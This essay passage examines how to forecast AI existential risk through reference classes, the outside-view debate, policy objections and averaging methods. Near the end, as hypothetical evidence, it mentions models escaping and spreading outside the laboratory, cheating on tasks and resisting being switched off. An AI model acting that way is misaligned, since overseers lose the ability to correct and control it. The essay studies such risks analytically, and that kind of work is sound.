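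The skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and they put much of the danger in later centuries. If their misses mean that AI is arriving far sooner than they thought, some of that danger belongs in this century, and skeptics who agree should raise their estimate of the risk by 2100. The size of the increase depends on whether people will be able to control such systems, and neither group has a forecasting record on that yet.

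Forecasts of smaller disasters could begin to provide a track record. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses and may learn about larger risks from them. The new dashboard also includes forecasts of harm on this smaller scale, including incidents in which AI acts against its developers' intentions. Those forecasts can be checked within a few years, and they concern what AI does to people, which is much closer to the disputed part of the estimate than AI's mathematics scores are.

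## How should a forecaster weigh conflicting reference classes?

There is no track record to show whether people can control AI more capable than themselves, so a forecaster who wants a starting probability has to base one on other events. But AI belongs to several classes of event with very different base rates, and the data alone don't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

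*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem of conflicting reference classes with an old example about a rodeo. A thousand people attend, but only ten paid. Ten of the spectators are Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he paid is 1% if you treat him as a spectator, 90% if you treat him as a Scout and 67% if you treat him as a Canadian. The class that fits him best, Canadian Scouts, contains nobody else, so there is no record to consult.

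(As it happens, these numbers clear Alfred. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people, but only ten paid, so one of them must be both. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would return. Several classes taken together can sometimes reveal what none of them shows alone.)

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects not only people who define probability as a frequency. The other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the one that treats a probability as a personal degree of belief. A forecaster who calls 5% an opinion therefore still faces the problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) describes the real difficulty as understanding which objective considerations should constrain that opinion.

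Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when a forecaster makes many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models, and for the same 1,000 patients one predicts that 30% will be readmitted and the other predicts 10%. The hospital can treat those patients as a new reference class and wait. If 290 come back, the model that predicted 10% is wrong about this group, and the hospital can correct it. Repeating the process removes any large disagreement between the models. But it still doesn't give a single correct probability for any one patient, and it requires many cases, while AI more capable than people will arrive for the first time only once.

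### Reference class tennis

In a 2010 post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis" over AI. The user taw had compared AI to failed prophecies of a new world, and Hanson had compared it to the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design.

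He also noticed that, whatever happened, the right class would look obvious afterwards, which is too late to help a forecaster. If one AI suddenly improved itself far beyond everyone else, people would say it had been like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it had been like farming, and if nothing happened, they would compare the predictions to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

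Yudkowsky accepted the outside view where psychologists had tested it. Suppose a student planned to finish the last three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, but finished them one, one and two days early. If the student now promises to be eight days early, a forecaster should predict one day and ignore the explanation of why this time will be different, because the assignments are so similar. Hanson extrapolated from growth modes, which are a handful of events with different causes, spread over hundreds of millions of years. Yudkowsky found the extrapolation interesting but didn't believe it. He objected mainly to the further advice to stop there and distrust any argument about how a self-improving AI would work, because studies of homework can't justify that advice.

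Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of ending the conversation, since he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. He thought the two views differed only in degree, and he asked Yudkowsky to look at how well other people had done with the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving". That is a fair request, but growth rates have a good record mainly over decades, and Hanson was applying them to whole eras.

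Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about this since at least 2005, when Yudkowsky told Hanson that the outside view needs cases almost as alike as repeated draws from one source. He said people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing set no such condition.

By 2021 people were using "outside view" so loosely that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wanted them to stop using the term. He had heard it applied to extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and feeling that an idea sounded too strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He listed Cotra's biological forecast among the things people call outside views and also among the things they call inside views. He worried that experiments on base rates were leading people to trust methods that those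 experiments had never tested.

Yudkowsky responded that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, the comparison is an analogy, and nobody should call it the outside view. This rule works well for homework, but the more mixed a class is, the more easily a new case qualifies. In Freitas-Groff's class of known extinction threats, AI is probably no more different from bioterrorism than bioterrorism is from an exploding star, so AI qualifies, even though a base rate for such a mixture gives very little information. A forecaster also has to ask whether the members share a cause that AI would share.

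Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should start a discussion rather than settle it, but he thinks comparing classes is useful even when people disagree about which to use. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their base rates suggests a reasonable range. Listing the classes also shows which ones support a high or low estimate. Among records of actual extinctions, for example, only the loss of large mammals after humans arrived supports a probability of 50% or more. Someone who gives AI a 60% chance of killing everyone must therefore be relying on that record or on arguments about AI itself, and a critic can ask which.

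In the discussion of his essay, Freitas-Groff said the exercise had led him to think that AI matters more and extinction is less likely than he had thought.

### Should governments ignore these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept forecasts of existential risk from AI as academic work but object to using them in policy. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that a probability doesn't provide one unless somebody can explain where it came from.

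A forecaster could base a probability on past cases, but these are a better guide to some events than to others. They are excellent for coin tosses. For car insurance, switching to a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro, Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations, or with countries that had withdrawn from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than any of these. In their view, we can learn nothing from extinct animals about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

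A probability could also come from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how technology and government will develop.

The forecaster is left to rely on their own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that past accuracy can show which of these to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about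 a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the exact forecaster is better.

That is a good reason not to defer to anyone's record on very small probabilities. But the example concerns only exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they leave out the reasons because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

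They then conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, because restrictions are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". One reader rightly asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Saying that a policy will probably make extinction more likely is a claim about the probability of extinction. They also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called a 15% estimate techno-optimistic. They consider 15% about a thousand times too high for that label. That implies a limit of around 0.015%, so they seem to have some number in mind too.

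Decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. If that chance is 0.2%, halving it saves $10 billion on average, so the rule pays for itself at anything higher. A government that compares only costs and benefits and rejects the rule is acting as though the chance is lower. No reference class justifies that lower figure, so the government can't defend its decision by saying that none justifies 0.2%.

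Courts face a similar difficulty, because they have to reach a verdict even if no one has found the perfect reference class for a piece of evidence. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) accepts that the problem arises everywhere in legal reasoning, but argues that this doesn't rule out formal analysis, provided everyone understands that choosing the class takes judgement.

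This answers only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. A government's decision shows only whether its probability estimate is above or below a threshold, and it doesn't give citizens a reason to accept the rule. The calculation also assumed that the rule would halve the risk, and forecasters can't get that figure from reference classes. Another reader of the essay pointed out that with climate change we can describe a world in which nobody tries to reduce emissions. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

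Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and would help even if the risk were negligible. The first reader added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. With a set of reference classes, a government can check how a policy would perform if the risk were 0.01% or 15%, without believing either number.

### Averaging the classes

Freitas-Groff's fifty-year estimates show how much forecasters can disagree. The figures for species and inventions come from the extinctions and survival record described earlier.

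| Class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Past inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Defects in products | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.29% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% |

The product-defect class has the most absurd range. Its lowest figure is a rough estimate of the chance that a defect in meat kills the person who eats it, and its highest is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. Neither has much to do with extinction, and Freitas-Groff considers this class one of his least informative.

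Suppose a forecaster leaves it out and gives each of the other three classes a third of the weight. The arithmetic mean is

(6.69% + 3.94% + 0.00539%) / 3 = 3.5%.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the forecaster divides each probability by one minus itself, which gives odds of 0.0717, 0.0410 and 0.0000539. The cube root of their product is 0.0054, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5%. The choice of averaging method therefore changes the answer by more than a factor of six, even with the same three probabilities and the same weights.

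The next table shows the effect of changing the weight on the species class or the figure that represents that class. When the weight changes, the other two classes split the rest equally.

| Weight on the species class | Figure used for that class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 6.69% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 6.69% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 6.69% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
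| One third | 67% | 24% | 1.6% |

With the arithmetic mean, moving the weight on the history of species from 10% to 90% is a huge change of opinion, but it raises the answer by less than four percentage points. No choice of weights could take the answer above 6.69%, because an average can't exceed its largest member. Replacing the 6.69% with the highest figure in the class, 67%, adds twenty percentage points with the weights unchanged. That figure is the human toll on genera of large mammals, with no allowance for humans being exceptional. The choice of cases inside a class can therefore matter more than the weight on the class. Two people who argue about how seriously to take the history of species may actually disagree about whether lemurs count as a more capable species.

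With the geometric mean, by contrast, changing the weight multiplies the answer by about twenty, while changing the figure only triples it, because the tiny probability for known threats greatly lowers the mean. One extremely small number can make the result tiny, even if all the others are large. Freitas-Groff's list of known threats includes a collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly chance of at most 10^−660. If a forecaster added that as a fourth class and gave each class a quarter of the weight, the geometric mean would have more than 160 zeros after the decimal point. To limit such effects, Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest estimate before taking a geometric mean.

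The right average depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. Someone who assigns a one-third chance each to AI resembling a new species, earlier inventions or an asteroid should use the arithmetic mean, by the ordinary rules of probability. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's estimates of the same risk. The arithmetic mean suits reference class tennis better, because the frequency of asteroids is not a noisy estimate of the risk from AI.

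Weighting reference classes can also be abused. Alexander's list of human species that replaced their predecessors has a base rate of about 100%, so giving it even 5% of the weight adds about five percentage points to the answer. Someone could then split that class into three similar ones and ask for 5% each. Freitas-Groff reduces the weight of classes that largely repeat one another. A forecaster should also give a class no weight until someone has explained why AI would share its causes.

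Freitas-Groff puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, across all his reference classes and several ways of combining them. The average is 3.75% using arithmetic means and 0.03% using geometric means. He concludes that single-digit or low double-digit percentage estimates of existential risk fit the historical record well. He also thinks the risk is too large to dismiss as a case of "Pascal's mugging", an argument for acting on a tiny probability because the stakes are enormous.

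These figures can't be compared directly with the 20% and 0.12% from the 2023 forecasters' study, because they cover different outcomes and periods. Freitas-Groff's figures cover only extinction in the fifty years after superhuman AI appears, while the study's also include a lasting collapse of civilization and run until 2100.

### Why people choose different weights

Forecasters can agree on every number in these tables and still choose different weights. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace disputes about AI more to differing philosophies of technological change than to technical knowledge. They compare "transformationalists," who expect AI to transform society, with "skeptics," who doubt it. Whether AI will kill anyone is a separate question. The two camps disagree about whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead people can usefully predict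 technology, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. Fisher and Severini think science can't settle any of these questions.

One example is a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data on long-run change. Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in the history of technology, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves look much the same until growth begins to slow, so it's hard to tell from the historical data who is right.

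Both methods have produced wrong forecasts. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%. Use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have the heavier burden of argument because they have to defend an answer to all three questions. This is true of those who call the transformation inevitable, but less so of those who think it likely. Steady progress would also lead AI to overtake people, only later than exponential progress would. Doubt about non-biological intelligence matters much less in practice now that AI solves open problems in mathematics, whether or not we call that ability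 intelligence. And a skeptic who is sure that AI will stay modest is also making a long-range forecast that progress will level off soon enough.

Their account helps explain the weights. Someone who sees history as a series of accelerations will naturally compare AI to new species and new growth modes, while someone who sees mostly slow change and exaggerated hopes will prefer earlier inventions and failed predictions. The two groups in the 2023 study differed in roughly this way.

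Fisher and Severini also point out that believing powerful AI is coming can help bring it about. Companies and governments that think it is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first. This is another reason to be careful with base rates from natural disasters, since predicting an asteroid's path doesn't change it.

### From a base rate to a forecast

The average of several classes is only a starting point. Freitas-Groff suggests adjusting it by asking what each further argument implies about the odds. The rule is

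new odds = old odds × (*a* / *b*),

where *a* is the chance of seeing the evidence if AI is going to cause extinction, and *b* is the chance of seeing it if AI is not.

The equal-weight average of 3.5% is the same as odds of about 1 to 27. Suppose testers now report that leading models can survive and spread on their own outside the laboratory, the finding that Blake and Yael considered in the 2023 study. The forecasts of Yael, who was in the concerned group, imply that this report would multiply the odds by about 1.5, while those of Blake, a skeptic, imply a factor of 1.1. A forecaster who starts from 3.5% would move to 5.2% with Yael's ratio and to 3.9% with Blake's. This is only an illustration, because their estimates were for existential catastrophe.

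Yael's starting odds were about 150 times Blake's, but their likelihood ratios for this evidence differed by only about a third, so nearly all of their disagreement came from their starting odds.

The rule can also be used backwards, to find how strong the evidence for an estimate would have to be. Kokotajlo's reported estimate of 80% for AI killing everyone equals odds of 4 to 1. To reach that from 3.5%, someone would need evidence about 109 times as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't. No single experiment provides evidence nearly that strong, but four independent arguments could together if each multiplied the odds by a little more than three.

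Arguments about AI are seldom independent. If a model cheats on its tasks and also resists being switched off, both behaviors may come from the same fault in its training, and counting each in full would then exaggerate the danger. Forecasters can also double-count a consideration they used to set their starting estimate. If they gave the species class a large weight because AI may become more intelligent than people, they can't use that possibility again to raise the odds.
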